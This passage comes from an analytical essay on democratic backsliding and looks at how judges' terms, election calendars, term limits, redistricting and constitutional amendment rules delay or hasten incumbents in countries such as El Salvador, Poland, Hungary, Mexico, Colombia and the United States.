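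The model also helps explain why Fidesz added judges to the Constitutional Court instead of dismissing the old ones. Kosař and Šipulová suspect that governments like enlargement because it appears compatible with the rule of law, whereas cutting seats interferes more openly with judges' independence. If Fidesz reasoned this way, part of the delay in Hungary came from its own choice to move gradually.

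An incumbent with a friendly court has the opposite problem, because it wants its judges to stay. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Judicial Overstay* describes how Thailand's military junta extended the terms of most of the country's constitutional judges past their scheduled end in 2017.

### How long Latin American judges served

Erosion went far in all three cases, so they overstate how often terms fail. The political scientists Aníbal Pérez-Liñán and Andrea Castagnola have compiled a record of high-court judges across Latin America that includes governments that left their courts alone. In *Los legados de la inestabilidad judicial en América Latina* (2017), they calculated how likely a Supreme Court justice was to leave in a typical year between 1900 and 2010. The figure was about 6 percent in the United States (included for comparison), 9 percent in Brazil and Costa Rica, and 24 percent in Bolivia,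 El Salvador and Honduras. A Costa Rican justice could expect to serve 12 years and a Bolivian justice barely four.

If 6 percent of judges leave each year, half of those an incumbent inherits will have left after about 11 years. At 9 percent it takes a little over seven years, and at 24 percent about two and a half. A Bolivian president who did nothing unusual by local standards would have seen most of the court turn over within one term.

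High turnover does not always mean that a government broke the rules. Honduras's 24 percent is close to what four-year terms produce by law. The region's average fixed constitutional term was five years in 1925 and eight in 2015, so many judges were never meant to stay long. *Los legados* therefore also counts the years in which most of a Supreme Court left together. It finds 26 in El Salvador, 22 in Bolivia, three in Costa Rica, one in Chile and none in Brazil. Mass departures should be rare where terms are staggered, but they happen regularly where all terms end at once, so these counts also mix lawful renewals with purges. *Presidential Control of High Courts in Latin America* (2009) tried to separate the two by modelling the arrival of new justices as a result of legal and biological causes on one side and political conditions on the other.

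*The paradox of judicial reforms in Latin America* covers 3,994 judges from 1900 to 2021. In a year without constitutional reform of the courts, a judge had about a 15 percent chance of leaving. The chance rose to 28 percent in a year when a reform weakened the court, and to 21 percent even when a reform strengthened it, for example by lengthening terms or adding powers. On a nine-member court, this means between one and two departures in a year without reform, about two with a strengthening reform, and two or three with a weakening one.

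Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán argue that any rewriting of the rules gives politicians a chance to replace the judges. The Dominican constitution of 1963 promised to protect judicial tenure by law, but only after the National Assembly had purged the sitting judges. Of the 54 reforms in the data that strengthened the courts, 19 also contained provisions that weakened them. The most sweeping recent case is Mexico, where a reform in 2024–25 replaced nearly all federal and state judges through popular elections, as Judicature's *Mexico’s Judicial Elections* (2026) reports.

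Political turmoil could produce both new constitutions and departing judges without one causing the other. *Judicial Instability and Endogenous Constitutional Change* (2014) used a two-stage statistical model to address this problem and concluded that constitutional change is a significant cause of judicial turnover. The data are at best a rough guide to what elected leaders do, because they also include military governments, which raise the exit rate sharply. Judges appointed by the current president or ruling party were less likely to leave than others, which fits the pattern of elected incumbents pushing out their rivals' judges, even though some scholars expect judges to retire when their own side can name the successor.

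### Do terms in a constitution hold better than terms in a statute?

In Argentina, the constitutional rule on Supreme Court justices' tenure held up no better than the statutory rule on the court's size, even though a constitution is usually harder to change than a statute. The constitution grants the justices life tenure, while an ordinary law sets the number of seats. Governments changed that number at least five times between 1950 and 2006. Between 1947 and 1983, they also forced a majority of the justices out of office seven times, in several cases around the time of a coup.

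The United States has the same arrangement, with life tenure in the constitution and the number of justices in a statute, and both rules have held. Roosevelt needed only an ordinary law to enlarge the court, but Congress did not pass one. In each country the two rules fared about the same, which suggests that a rule's legal rank matters less than whether politicians expect breaking it to hurt them politically. In *Decay or Erosion?*, Šipulová and Kosař (2024) reach a similar view from Europe. They find that formal protections for courts failed surprisingly easily once governments attacked them. They also stress the informal customs that support written rules, such as choosing the most senior judge as chief justice. These customs are strong while everyone accepts them, but a new law can easily override them.

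Poland gives some support to the constitutional view. The constitution sets the Tribunal's 15 seats and nine-year terms, and Law and Justice changed neither because it lacked the votes to amend the constitution. At the Supreme Court, where statutes set the retirement age and the number of judges, the party lowered the age and raised the number from 81 to 120. The party still gained control of the Tribunal by deciding who could take up the seats and which judges could hear cases.

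The Latin American data show a similar shift from one method to another. Judges were more likely to leave courts whose size the constitution fixes than courts that a legislature can enlarge by statute. The coefficients in *The paradox of judicial reforms* imply a rise in the annual risk of departure from 15 percent to roughly 20 percent. The likely reason is that a government that can't add seats has to empty existing ones. Life tenure lowers the risk to around 9 percent, even though it gives presidents a stronger incentive to attack. The study can't show what difference it makes to set terms in the constitution rather than by statute, because it tracks only constitutional provisions. Putting a term in the constitution may not have made it much harder to change, since Latin American constitutions lasted an average of 16.5 years between 1789 and 2001, compared with 76.6 in western Europe.

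Fixing judges' terms in the constitution seems to protect them best when the incumbent lacks the votes to amend it and other officials would refuse to help him ignore it. Orbán had the votes, and Bukele's legislators were willing to ignore the text. Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil had neither advantage. In 2019 his government proposed lowering the retirement age to open seats on the Supreme Court, a change that required a constitutional amendment. Bisarya and Rogers describe his legislative coalition as precarious, and his attacks on the court remained largely verbal. When he left office, most of its judges were still appointees of earlier presidents.

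## Election cycles and term limits

A fixed election date can delay an incumbent or hurry him. It delays a leader who has no legislative majority and can't get one until voters choose a new legislature. Bukele, for example, had to wait for an election. It hurries a leader who already has a majority, because a friendlier court or an electoral map drawn in his favor helps him at the next election only if it is in place by then. An election can also remove an incumbent before he has done what he planned, as happened to Bolsonaro.

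### Waiting for a majority

When Bukele won the presidency, El Salvador elected its president every five years and its legislature every three, so the two votes seldom coincided. Bukele took office on 1 June 2019, thirteen months into the legislature's term. His party, Nuevas Ideas, had not registered in time for that year's presidential election, so he had run with GANA, a small party that held few of the 84 legislative seats. The two parties that had held the presidency since 1989 had most of the rest.

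Bukele openly tried to shorten the wait once. On 9 February 2020 he walked into the assembly chamber with armed soldiers and police to press legislators to approve a 109-million-dollar loan for his security plan. He sat in the assembly president's chair, prayed, and left after giving the legislators a week to comply. The next day the Constitutional Chamber ordered him not to use the armed forces in this way, and the legislators did not approve the loan that week.

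Bukele gained far more from the scheduled election than he had from the soldiers. On 28 February 2021 his party, Nuevas Ideas, won 56 seats, two-thirds of the legislature and enough to appoint and remove senior judges. The new legislature met on 1 May, 23 months after he took office, and removed the Constitutional Chamber's judges the same day.

The legislative calendar delayed Bukele, but probably by less than the full 23 months, because he needed some of that time to build a party. If El Salvador had voted for a legislature in June 2019, Nuevas Ideas would have had no registered slate and few known candidates, and Bukele might have ended up with a minority again.

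How long a president waits for a chance to win a legislative majority depends on when in the legislature's term he takes office. If he takes office at a random point, he waits half a term on average, which is 18 months for a legislature with a three-year term and two years for one with a four-year term. If the presidential and legislative elections are held on the same day, he either wins a majority at once or waits a full term. Prime ministers rarely face this problem, since they normally need a majority to take office.

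### Hurrying before the next vote

Rogers and Bisarya describe democratic erosion as "gradual but rapid" in *Constitutional Design After Backsliding*. They mean that each step is small, so the process looks slow compared with a coup, but the steps follow one another much faster than political change normally does. Incumbents often gather power and tilt the electoral field within a single term because they want the changes in place before they face voters again.

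Between 2015 and 2019, Poland's Law and Justice party turned the courts into allies and brought the prosecution service, the civil service and much of the media under its political control. It did this with a simple majority and without amending the constitution. It could finish within one parliamentary term only because it had found ways around the judges' terms of office.

An invented example shows why a government might hurry. Suppose it expects to lose the next election by two points but would gain three from biased public television. It keeps power if it takes over the broadcaster a month before the vote, but if it needs a month longer, it loses and the new government appoints the broadcaster's next director. A delay that would hardly matter early in the term can therefore remove the government from office near the end. Rogers and Bisarya describe the danger as a passing majority that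 enters office and locks the door behind it. They borrow a question from the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, who asked how many elections a movement should have to win to gain a given amount of authority.

The claim about speed is plausible but loosely measured. Rogers and Bisarya compare erosion with the normal pace of politics without quantifying either, and they study tactics that incumbents used, so their work captures less about leaders who moved slowly or gave up. Lührmann and Lindberg's median episode of about five and a half years is longer than one term in most countries. Both findings can be true if incumbents take the steps that protect them at the next election in their first term and the remaining steps in later terms. Some incumbents with majorities started slowly, as in Turkey and India. An early start also does not guarantee that an incumbent will stay in power. Law and Justice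 won again in 2019 but lost its majority in October 2023.

### Term limits as the incumbent's deadline

A term limit sets a date by which a president must leave office, however popular he is. A president who wants to stay must change the limit before that date, and he must first secure whatever he needs to change it, such as a friendly court or a larger majority.

In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) surveyed countries whose constitutions limited presidential terms at any time after 2000. They identified 234 occasions, in 106 countries, on which a president's final permitted term ran out, and wrote a memo on what happened in each country in the years before. A president could be counted more than once, as Álvaro Uribe was for 2006 and 2010. They excluded terms that had not expired by August 2018.

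Failed attempts are harder to identify than successful ones, since many presidents suggest staying and then drop the idea. The researchers counted an informal proposal only if the president had taken concrete steps and the proposal had caused some unrest. They included Zambia's Frederick Chiluba, who pushed for an amendment and withdrew his support the day before the bill was due in parliament. They excluded Cristina Fernández de Kirchner of Argentina because she never acted on her supporters' suggestion that she run for a third term.

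They found 60 attempts to get around term limits, which they describe as about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their terms, although 60 out of 234 is nearer a quarter. Outside the strongest democracies, they put the share at about half. Six of the attempts were meant to benefit a past or future president rather than the one in office. Leaders who had first come to power through democratic elections made 46 of the attempts, and no one simply ignored the constitution.

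| Main route | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Ask a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

All 16 presidents who sought an amendment to abolish the term limit succeeded, while 11 of the 15 who sought one more term failed. Versteeg and colleagues doubt that abolition is easier to pass. They think the strongest presidents try to abolish the limit and weaker ones ask for what they hope to get. Presidents who expect to fail mostly don't try, so the overall success rate of two in three is also a poor guide to what would happen if an average president tried.

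Public resistance stopped most of the failed attempts to get around term limits. In Paraguay and Burkina Faso, protesters set fire to the legislature. An amendment gives opponents a visible target, and resistance was most effective when parties, unions, students, clergy and business joined in. Colombia's Constitutional Court is the only court in the survey that halted an attempt. It stopped Uribe in 2010, though it had earlier allowed the amendment that gave him a second term. Niger's court tried to stop an attempt and failed. In 30 percent of the successful attempts, a court helped the president stay in office. Attempts made through the courts failed only once, after a regional court intervened.

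These results indicate that a president who captures the court can use it to get around the term limit. Bukele's case falls outside the survey period but follows the same order, since the new judges were appointed first and then ruled on his re-election. The term limit therefore depends on the judges' terms, because a president who replaces judges before their terms end can have the new court remove the limit altogether.

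Successful presidents often acted years before the deadline, although one would expect a rush just before it. Uribe secured his first amendment in 2004, two years before his term was due to end, and Paul Kagame of Rwanda also acted two years early. Paul Biya of Cameroon acted three years early. In Tajikistan, Emomali Rahmon changed the limit in 2003 for a term ending in 2006, and again in 2016 for one ending in 2020. Uganda's Yoweri Museveni removed a rule that presidents could be no older than 75 in 2017, four years before the election it would have kept him out of. Most of these men faced little effective opposition, so their timing is a weak guide to what elected leaders in working democracies can do. Still, acting early leaves time for a second attempt if the first one fails. It may also reflect a fear that allies will start looking for a successor as the last year approaches.

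Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that presidents are more likely to obey a term limit if they can hope to return after a break. The break also gives other political forces time to grow. Four of the six presidents who tried to govern through a chosen successor failed, although Vladimir Putin kept control of Russia after leaving the presidency to Dmitry Medvedev in 2008 and returned to the office in 2012. A compulsory break therefore seems to weaken an incumbent more than its length suggests. The risk of losing control makes the break effective, but it may also tempt him to avoid it.

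### Longer terms and moved elections

An incumbent can also lengthen each term instead of changing the number of terms. Four of the 40 amendment attempts in the survey by Versteeg and colleagues did this, and two succeeded, including Burundi's 2018 referendum, which extended the term from five years to seven. A longer term also weakens the protection that other calendars give. The 4.8 years needed to win a majority on a court like Poland's would take up nearly all of a five-year term, but would leave more than two years of a seven-year term in which to use that majority.

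Several African governments have recently made or sought such changes. In November 2025, Benin's National Assembly lengthened the terms of presidents and legislators from five years to seven. It kept the two-term limit, and President Patrice Talon, then finishing his second term, did not run in the April 2026 election, so the extra years went to his successor. Togo's legislature adopted a constitution in 2024 that moved executive power from the president to a head of government whom parliament chooses, with no limit on terms. Faure Gnassingbé, president since 2005, took the new post in May 2025. In February 2026, Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a bill that would postpone the 2028 election to 2030 and keep President Emmerson Mnangagwa in office until then.

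Postponing a vote is rarer, and all three presidents in the survey who relied on it stayed past their term. Presidents usually justify postponement by citing instability, which can be genuine. Rogers and Bisarya describe how the Central African Republic fell into a constitutional crisis when a presidential term ran out during the Covid-19 pandemic. The country could not hold the election, and its constitution barred amendments to the term limit.

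Incumbents can also bring elections forward, as El Salvador's did when they moved the 2029 presidential vote to 2027. An early election lets a popular leader face voters before his support fades or the opposition organises. It can also shorten the leader's time in office. Sri Lanka's Supreme Court decided that President Chandrika Kumaratunga had lost a year of her term by calling an election a year early.

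### Redrawing districts without waiting for the census

US states redraw their congressional districts after the census at the start of each decade, so the next new maps would normally come into use in 2032. But federal law doesn't forbid states to redraw in between, and where a state's constitution also permits it, the ten-year interval is largely a custom. In the summer of 2025 President Donald Trump urged Texas Republicans to redraw early so that the party could defend its narrow House majority in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Texas had a new map by the end of August. A federal court blocked the map in November, but the Supreme Court let the state use it.

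Boston 25 News reports in *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* that Republicans in eight states redrew districts and hoped to gain up to 15 seats in seven of them. Not every new map bypassed the fixed calendar. Cameron (2026) points out in *Why Republican redistricting flopped* that Ohio's constitution required a redraw and that Utah's new map followed a successful lawsuit against the old one. California's Democrats drew their map in response to Texas, and voters approved it. Indiana's Republicans tried to pass a map and failed.

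| State | Aim of the new map | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Five more Republican seats | Republicans won one of the five and lost two they already held |
| Florida | Up to four more Republican seats | Democrats won most of the targeted districts |
| Ohio | Two more Republican seats | Democrats kept both and gained at least two others |
| North Carolina | One more Republican seat | The targeted Democrat led on the early count |
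| Alabama | One more Republican seat | Both Democratic incumbents won |
| Louisiana | One more Republican seat | The district went to a December runoff |
| Tennessee | One more Republican seat | The legislature split Memphis, a Democratic city, among three districts |
| Missouri | A Republican gain | Courts restored the old map, and voters rejected the new one |
| California | Several more Democratic seats | Democrats took seats from Republicans |
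| Utah | Compliance with a court ruling | Democrats won a new Salt Lake City seat |

In April 2026 the Supreme Court weakened the Voting Rights Act's protection of districts with Black majorities. Louisiana, Alabama and Tennessee then redrew their maps in time for the November election. By 3 June the Associated Press had concluded that Republicans were ahead in the contest over maps (*Republicans won the redistricting battle*, ABC News, 2026). Drawing and passing a map evidently takes months at most, so when states keep to the ten-year redistricting cycle, they spend almost all of it waiting.

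Courts can reverse redistricting even after a primary, as happened in Missouri. The state used its new map in the August primary. The New Republic's *Republicans Tried to Steal House Seats. It Backfired Big Time* (2026) reports that the courts then restored the earlier map for the general election, which left candidates with nominations from districts that no longer applied.

To win more districts with the same voters, a party has to accept smaller margins in each, so a map drawn for partisan gain can fail when a few voters change sides. Suppose a party has 165 of 300 voters, spread over three districts of 100. If it has 62, 61 and 42 voters in the three districts, it wins two seats. If it redraws the lines to have 55 in each, it wins all three. But if six of its voters in every district then change sides, it still wins two seats under the first map and wins none under the second.

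Republicans thought their margins in the redrawn districts were safe. The Associated Press estimated that Trump would have won more than 54 percent of the 2024 vote in all but one of them. But the maps were based on that year's results, and by November 2026 voters were unhappy with Trump, the economy and the war with Iran. According to the AP's voter poll, reported by Boston 25 News, about a third of Hispanic voters backed the Republican in their House race, while roughly four in ten had voted for Trump two years earlier. Texas Republicans had drawn part of their map assuming that Hispanic voters' 2024 shift would last.

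In *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, Rakich (2026) compared the House seats Republicans won under the new maps with those they would have won under the old lines in the same election. He concluded that the new maps won them several extra seats nationally. He found that the maps helped in Texas and Florida, but thought North Carolina's might have backfired. Many commentators concluded instead that the maps had backfired. CBS News' *Did Republican efforts to redistrict the House turn into a dummymander?* applied that term, which means a partisan map that helps the other side, to Texas because Democrats ended up with more seats there than before. Rakich's comparison is better because comparing seats before and after the election mixes the effect of the map with the effect of the national swing.

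The national effect was modest even on paper. Trump carried 230 districts under the 2024 lines and would have carried 234 under the 2026 lines, according to *Trump's redistricting wars are not over yet* in The Downballot, a newsletter that openly supports the Democrats. A net shift of four districts could decide a House as closely divided as the one elected in 2024, but it was far too small to do so in 2026. Rakich gives the Democrats at least 257 seats, their highest total since 2008 and well above the 218 needed for a majority. Republicans would have lost the House even if they had won all 15 of the seats they hoped to gain. Although they had avoided the usual schedule for redrawing districts, they still had to face voters on the fixed election date.

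### What the midterms changed

Democrats also took the Senate, with at least 54 of 100 seats, according to CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates as Democrats prepare to take Congress* (2026). The new Congress sits from 3 January 2027. From then on, according to Hindustan Times' *Democrats win US House control, inch closer to Senate majority* (2026), Trump can't pass bills with Republican votes alone, and House Democrats can issue subpoenas and begin impeachment proceedings. Because the Senate confirms federal judges and senior officials, he will also need Democratic votes or abstentions to fill vacancies that arise in the second half of his term.

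Even if Democrats controlled Congress, they could not govern against President Trump, because he would keep the veto and removing a president takes 67 senators. Many of his administration's actions since January 2025 did not depend on new legislation, so a hostile Congress would limit them less directly than his bills.

Trump had a friendly Congress for a little over 23 months, from 20 January 2025 until a new Congress was seated on 3 January 2027 and he could no longer legislate through his own party. Bukele waited 23 months for a friendly legislature, and once it was seated he had the power to replace a court in a day. A short legislative cycle therefore protects a democracy only while voters are turning against the incumbent, because an incumbent who is gaining support gets his majority sooner.

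In most of the attempts at aggrandizement that Laebens counted, the incumbent eventually left office. Election defeats ended the governments of both Bolsonaro and the Law and Justice party. These defeats stopped further changes through the presidency or the legislature and gave their successors a chance to begin repairs, but did not by themselves undo the changes already made.

The election calendar also affects the measurement of erosion. V-Dem's *Democratic Backsliding Reaches Western Democracies, with U.S. Decline “Unprecedented”* (2026) reports that the US score on its liberal democracy index, which adds the rule of law and checks on the executive to the electoral measures, fell by 24 percent in 2025, dropping the country from 20th to 51st place. But V-Dem's experts rate the conduct of elections only in years with a national vote, so those ratings could not change in 2025. Staffan Lindberg,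 who leads the project, called the midterms a critical test. In other countries, too, damage that a government does to elections between votes may not appear in the data until the next election year, which would make steady erosion look sudden.

The midterms also changed who can redraw districts before the next vote. The Downballot counts seven states, including Texas, Georgia and North Carolina, where Republicans lost the power to pass new maps in 2027. They can still do so in ten at most. Democrats gained the opportunity in five states and could target up to a dozen before 2028, but they often face more legal hurdles, and some Democratic legislators have already said they would rather not redraw maps.

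## Constitutional amendment procedures

A party that wins a legislative majority can pass ordinary laws straight away, but it usually needs more votes, more time, or both to change the constitution. A two-thirds requirement can stop a party with 60 percent of the seats for as long as its opponents stay united, but it doesn't delay a party with 70 percent. A required waiting period delays both parties equally.

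### Which procedures add time

The intervening-election rule adds the most delay. One legislature passes an amendment, and the legislature chosen at the next election confirms or rejects it. Rogers and Bisarya cite Sweden and the Netherlands as examples and mention variants in Georgia and Ukraine. A party that wins control of a legislature with a four-year term cannot complete an amendment until the first day of the next legislature, four years later. Passing the amendment early doesn't bring that date forward, but it gives voters longer to consider the amendment before they vote. Sweden protects that time by generally requiring a proposal to reach parliament at least nine months before the election.

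Some constitutions require a waiting period but no election. Italy's parliament votes twice on an amendment, at least three months apart. Ecuador's 1998 constitution required a year between the first and second debates. In Canada, the House of Commons can proceed without the Senate's consent if it passes the amendment again after 180 days.

A second vote adds time only if the votes must fall in different sessions, since a legislature can otherwise vote twice on the same day. Colombia's congress must pass an amendment in two consecutive ordinary sessions, which it can do in under a year. Of the 49 US states whose legislatures must send amendments to the voters, Ballotpedia counts 36 that require approval in one session and nine that require it in two successive sessions. In the other four, the number of sessions depends on the size of the vote. Where two sessions are required, the legislature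 can reject the amendment in the second or never bring it to the floor.

Requiring a referendum delays a constitutional amendment only briefly compared with the length of a judge's term. The possibility that voters may reject the amendment is a bigger obstacle for the incumbent than the delay. In Turkey, parliament approved the switch to a presidential system on 21 January 2017, and voters confirmed it 12 weeks later.

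Ratification by states requires the consent of more bodies but seldom imposes a waiting period. American states took 100 days in 1971 to ratify the Twenty-sixth Amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18. Under the same procedure, they took from 1789 to 1992 to ratify the Twenty-seventh, on congressional pay. If one party controls most of the state legislatures, ratification may take very little time.

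### How El Salvador's legislature removed the wait

Under Article 248 of El Salvador's 1983 constitution, one legislature had to pass an amendment by simple majority and the next had to ratify it by two-thirds. Some amendments failed at the second step. El País's *Los diputados de Bukele aprueban por sorpresa un mecanismo de reforma constitucional* (2024) describes a ban on same-sex marriage that the legislature passed in April 2005 and the next one never ratified. Ana Figueroa, a Nuevas Ideas deputy, counted 14 amendments ratified since 1983 and 39 left unratified, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Congress amended Constitution Article 248 for enhanced legislative efficiency* (2024). She cited the figures to argue that the constitution needed regular revision, but they also suggest that ratification was not automatic.

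Nuevas Ideas had the votes to pass constitutional amendments from May 2021. That September, Bukele received a draft revising more than 200 articles, prepared under his vice-president, Félix Ulloa, according to the news agency EFE in *El Salvador Congress Ratifies Reform for Fast-Track Changes to Constitution* (El Salvador Now, 2025). If the party had passed amendments before the election of 4 February 2024, voters could have judged them, and the next legislature could have ratified them from its first day, 1 May. But the party never submitted the draft. By the election it also had less need for an amendment, because the judges it had installed in 2021 had already allowed Bukele to run again.

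The outgoing legislature amended Article 248 on 29 April 2024, 12 weeks after voters had chosen its successor and two days before that successor took office. At the last plenary session, a Nuevas Ideas deputy asked to change the agenda. The deputies waived the usual procedure and passed the amendment with 66 of 84 votes. The amendment kept the old route and added a new one, which let a single legislature both pass and ratify an amendment if three-quarters of its members voted to ratify. Figueroa described this as adding "one more lock." In the new 60-seat legislature, ratification needed 45 votes by the new route and 40 by the old one. Nuevas Ideas had just won 54 seats, so it could meet the higher threshold alone and no longer had to wait up to three years.

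The Constitutional Chamber had tried to prevent a vote at this point in the calendar. El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas Reforms Constitution, Despite Timeline Prohibitions* (2024) cites two rulings, 7-2012 and 33-2015, which held that an amendment must form part of the parties' platforms in a legislative election, so that voters know about it, and that a legislature could not pass one after the results were final. Marcela Villatoro of the opposition party ARENA raised this objection in the legislature. The text of Article 248, however, required only that two successive legislatures agree. Nuevas Ideas followed the text, and voters had no chance to judge the amendment before electing the legislature that would ratify it.

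The new legislature ratified the amendment by 57 votes to three on 29 January 2025, though it could have done so on 1 May 2024. (One Salvadoran newspaper dates the vote to the 28th, but EFE reported that it took place on a Wednesday, which fits the 29th, and Amnesty International's *Ratification of the constitutional reform deepens the risk of human rights abuses* (2025) also gives the 29th.) The rule explains only two days of the nine months between the two votes. The party wasn't waiting for a set date after that, and its reasons for the delay aren't clear.

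In El Salvador Now's *Constitución pasará a ser una simple ley* (2025), the constitutional lawyer Enrique Anaya pointed out that the new route had no minimum interval between passing an amendment and ratifying it. Salvadoran authorities arrested him in June 2025, and Human Rights Watch reported that his case was under seal. On 31 July the legislature used the new route to allow indefinite presidential re-election, lengthen the presidential term from five years to six and abolish the run-off. According to Olmedo, the process took three hours and 47 minutes from approval to ratification.

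One formality remained, because the official gazette had to publish an amendment before the legislature could ratify it. El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025) describes how Christian Guevara, who led the party's deputies, held up two certificates stating that the gazette had published the amendments that day. The newest issue on the gazette's website was a week old, and by noon the next day nobody had updated it. (The same account times the session from 4:34 to 9:57 p.m., which is longer than Olmedo's count.)

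The old rule therefore delayed only one of Nuevas Ideas' amendments, the one that made the wait optional. Article 248 also banned outright any change to the rules on presidential alternation. Olmedo notes that the party left this ban in place when it created the fast route, then disregarded it in July 2025.

Bukele might well have won an election fought over presidential re-election. Olmedo cites a survey in which 67.3 percent of Salvadorans had some or a lot of confidence in him, though 57.9 percent thought people who criticised the government were likely to suffer for it. Under the old procedure, he could still have had his amendment, but his opponents would have had an election campaign to argue against it.

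Bisarya and Rogers quote the legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan, who observes that large constitutional amendments typically come after a government has broken the bodies that hold it to account, and that they mainly make the damage permanent. In El Salvador, Bukele's party likewise took over the court in 2021 before amending the constitution in 2025. If an incumbent can gain control by other means first, a slow amendment procedure may not slow the takeover, but it does delay the point at which the changes become hard to reverse.

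### Hungary, Mexico and Ecuador

Hungary's old constitution set no waiting period for amendments. Two-thirds of its single-chamber parliament could change any part of it, and Fidesz and its Christian Democratic ally won 263 of 386 seats in April 2010. One clause required four-fifths of deputies to agree on how to draft a completely new constitution, but a two-thirds majority could repeal that clause, and the government used its majority to do so that July. Fidesz deputies introduced the new constitution, called the Fundamental Law, on 14 March 2011, and parliament passed it on 18 April, less than 11 months after Orbán took office. Voters had no say between the two dates. The Fundamental Law came into force on 1 January 2012.

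The new constitution also let Fidesz discard old case law. Bisarya and Rogers describe a later amendment that annulled the Constitutional Court's earlier decisions, including years of rulings on what constitutional rights meant, even though the new constitution repeated the old one's sections on rights almost word for word.

Amending Mexico's constitution requires the approval of two-thirds of the members present in each chamber of Congress and a majority of the 32 state legislatures. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador proposed an amendment to have judges elected by popular vote on 5 February 2024, and voters elected a new Congress on 2 June. The lower house passed the amendment on 4 September, three days after the new Congress first sat, and the Senate passed it on 11 September. More than the required 17 states had ratified it by the next day. López Obrador promulgated it on 15 September,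 and Mexicans voted for their first judges on 1 June 2025.

His party, Morena, and its allies controlled most of the state legislatures, so the states barely slowed the amendment. The Senate was a more serious obstacle because the coalition was short of two-thirds there. It reached exactly the 86 votes it needed after an opposition senator changed sides. Although Mexico's procedure required no waiting time, voters had heard about the proposal four months before they elected the Congress that passed it. They therefore had more of a chance to judge the amendment than Salvadoran voters had in 2024 under their country's intervening-election rule.

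A president can avoid the amendment procedure altogether, as Rafael Correa did in Ecuador. When he took office on 15 January 2007, he had no deputies in Congress, and constitutional amendments required a two-thirds vote there and a year between debates. He asked voters to approve a constituent assembly instead. In March the electoral tribunal removed 57 of the 100 deputies for obstructing the referendum, and on 15 April about 82 percent of voters said yes. They elected the assembly on 30 September, and it suspended Congress on 29 November. Correa had got rid of the hostile legislature within ten and a half months of taking office, less than the year required between debates on an amendment.

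Ecuador's voters approved the new constitution on 28 September 2008, 20 months after Rafael Correa took office. He spent much of that time campaigning for three national votes, any of which he could have lost. Bisarya and Rogers trace the method to Venezuela, where Hugo Chávez put the rules for electing delegates into the same referendum that asked whether to hold a constituent assembly. His supporters then won 93 percent of the seats, helped by an opposition boycott.

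| Change | Wait the rules required | Time taken | Voters' say before adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador, Article 248 | Until the next legislature met | Nine months, of which the rule required two days | None |
| El Salvador, re-election | None | Under four hours, by Olmedo's count | None |
| Hungary, Fundamental Law | None | Five weeks from bill to passage | None |
| Mexico, election of judges | None | 11 days from first vote to promulgation | General election after the proposal |
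| Ecuador, new constitution | A year between debates, which Correa bypassed | 20 months from taking office | Two referendums and an assembly election |

### Delay under Uribe in Colombia

Delay helped Colombia's opposition more than El Salvador's. Álvaro Uribe became president on 7 August 2002 and sent Congress a referendum bill the same day. Its proposals included shrinking Congress and freezing much public spending. According to Rogers and Bisarya's summary of political scientist Laura Gamboa's *Resisting Backsliding* (2022), opponents used parliamentary procedure to slow the president's initiatives. Support for the referendum fell from 81 percent in July 2002 to 46 percent in January 2003 (printed as January 2023 in their text). The government's allies also made concessions once they saw they were running out of time.

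Voters finally went to the polls on 25 October 2003. Most of those who voted said yes, but only one of the 15 questions passed, because a result counted only if a quarter of the electorate took part, and opponents had urged people to stay at home.

The delay may not have caused the fall in support. The first poll came before Uribe took office, when new presidents tend to be most popular, and the later one followed months of hard bargaining over the referendum's contents. Some of the drop would probably have occurred anyway. Such declines are part of the argument for delay, because an incumbent whose support is temporarily high gains most from acting at once, and a wait of six months or a year removes much of that advantage. The same wait does little against a leader like Bukele, who was still popular six years after taking office.

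A court ruling and the election calendar together ended Uribe's attempt at a third term. His supporters collected signatures in 2008 for a referendum to permit it, and Congress approved the bill in September 2009. The Constitutional Court struck it down on 26 February 2010. The court was concerned about the balance of power, and it also found that the promoters had far exceeded campaign spending limits, that Congress had changed the question people had signed, and that one chamber had opened a special session before the official gazette published the decree calling it. The presidential election was on 30 May, so Uribe had no time to start again.

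The Colombian judges treated late publication in the gazette as a serious defect. In El Salvador, Guevara's certificates were enough because nobody who could reject them wanted to.

Rogers and Bisarya also see a problem with how Colombia's opposition gained time. It had no formal right to delay a bill, so it engineered procedural irregularities and exploited loopholes, as incumbents who erode democracy also do. Rogers and Bisarya conclude that constitutions should give the opposition a regular way to delay bills, so that the dispute doesn't depend on which side had the better motives.

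### Do harder procedures reduce the number of amendments?

If amendment rules slow governments down, countries with harder rules should amend their constitutions less often. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, tested this with data on 790 past and present constitutions. They compared amendment rates with formal rules, including the required majority, the number of bodies that must approve and whether the legislature must vote in more than one session. They also included amendment culture, their term for shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable. They had no direct measure of this, so they used the amendment rate under each country's previous constitution.

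Amendment culture predicted the rate of amendment better than the rules did. Most of the rules had no statistically significant effect, and some effects were the opposite of what was expected. Countries that required votes in several sessions amended their constitutions more often than those that did not. One possible reason is that drafters who require a second session often require fewer votes in exchange, so the procedure as a whole is no harder.

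The political scientist George Tsebelis disputes the result, which he attributes to the wrong variables and an unsuitable method in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2021). In his chapter *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*, he sees no reason why decisions today should depend on how often politicians amended an earlier constitution. He also finds that most of the democracies he checked kept much the same amendment rules when they replaced their constitutions, so those rules could explain a steady rate of amendment without any role for culture.

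The last objection is that including the previous amendment rate in the model can hide the effects of the current rules if those rules persist from one constitution to the next, because the previous rate then already contains their effect. Tsebelis demonstrated this with simulated data, in which he set the true effects of three rules at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3 and the effect of the previous amendment rate at 0.8. With 100 observations, the estimates were −0.58, 0.10 and −0.01 for the rules and 0.98 for the previous rate.

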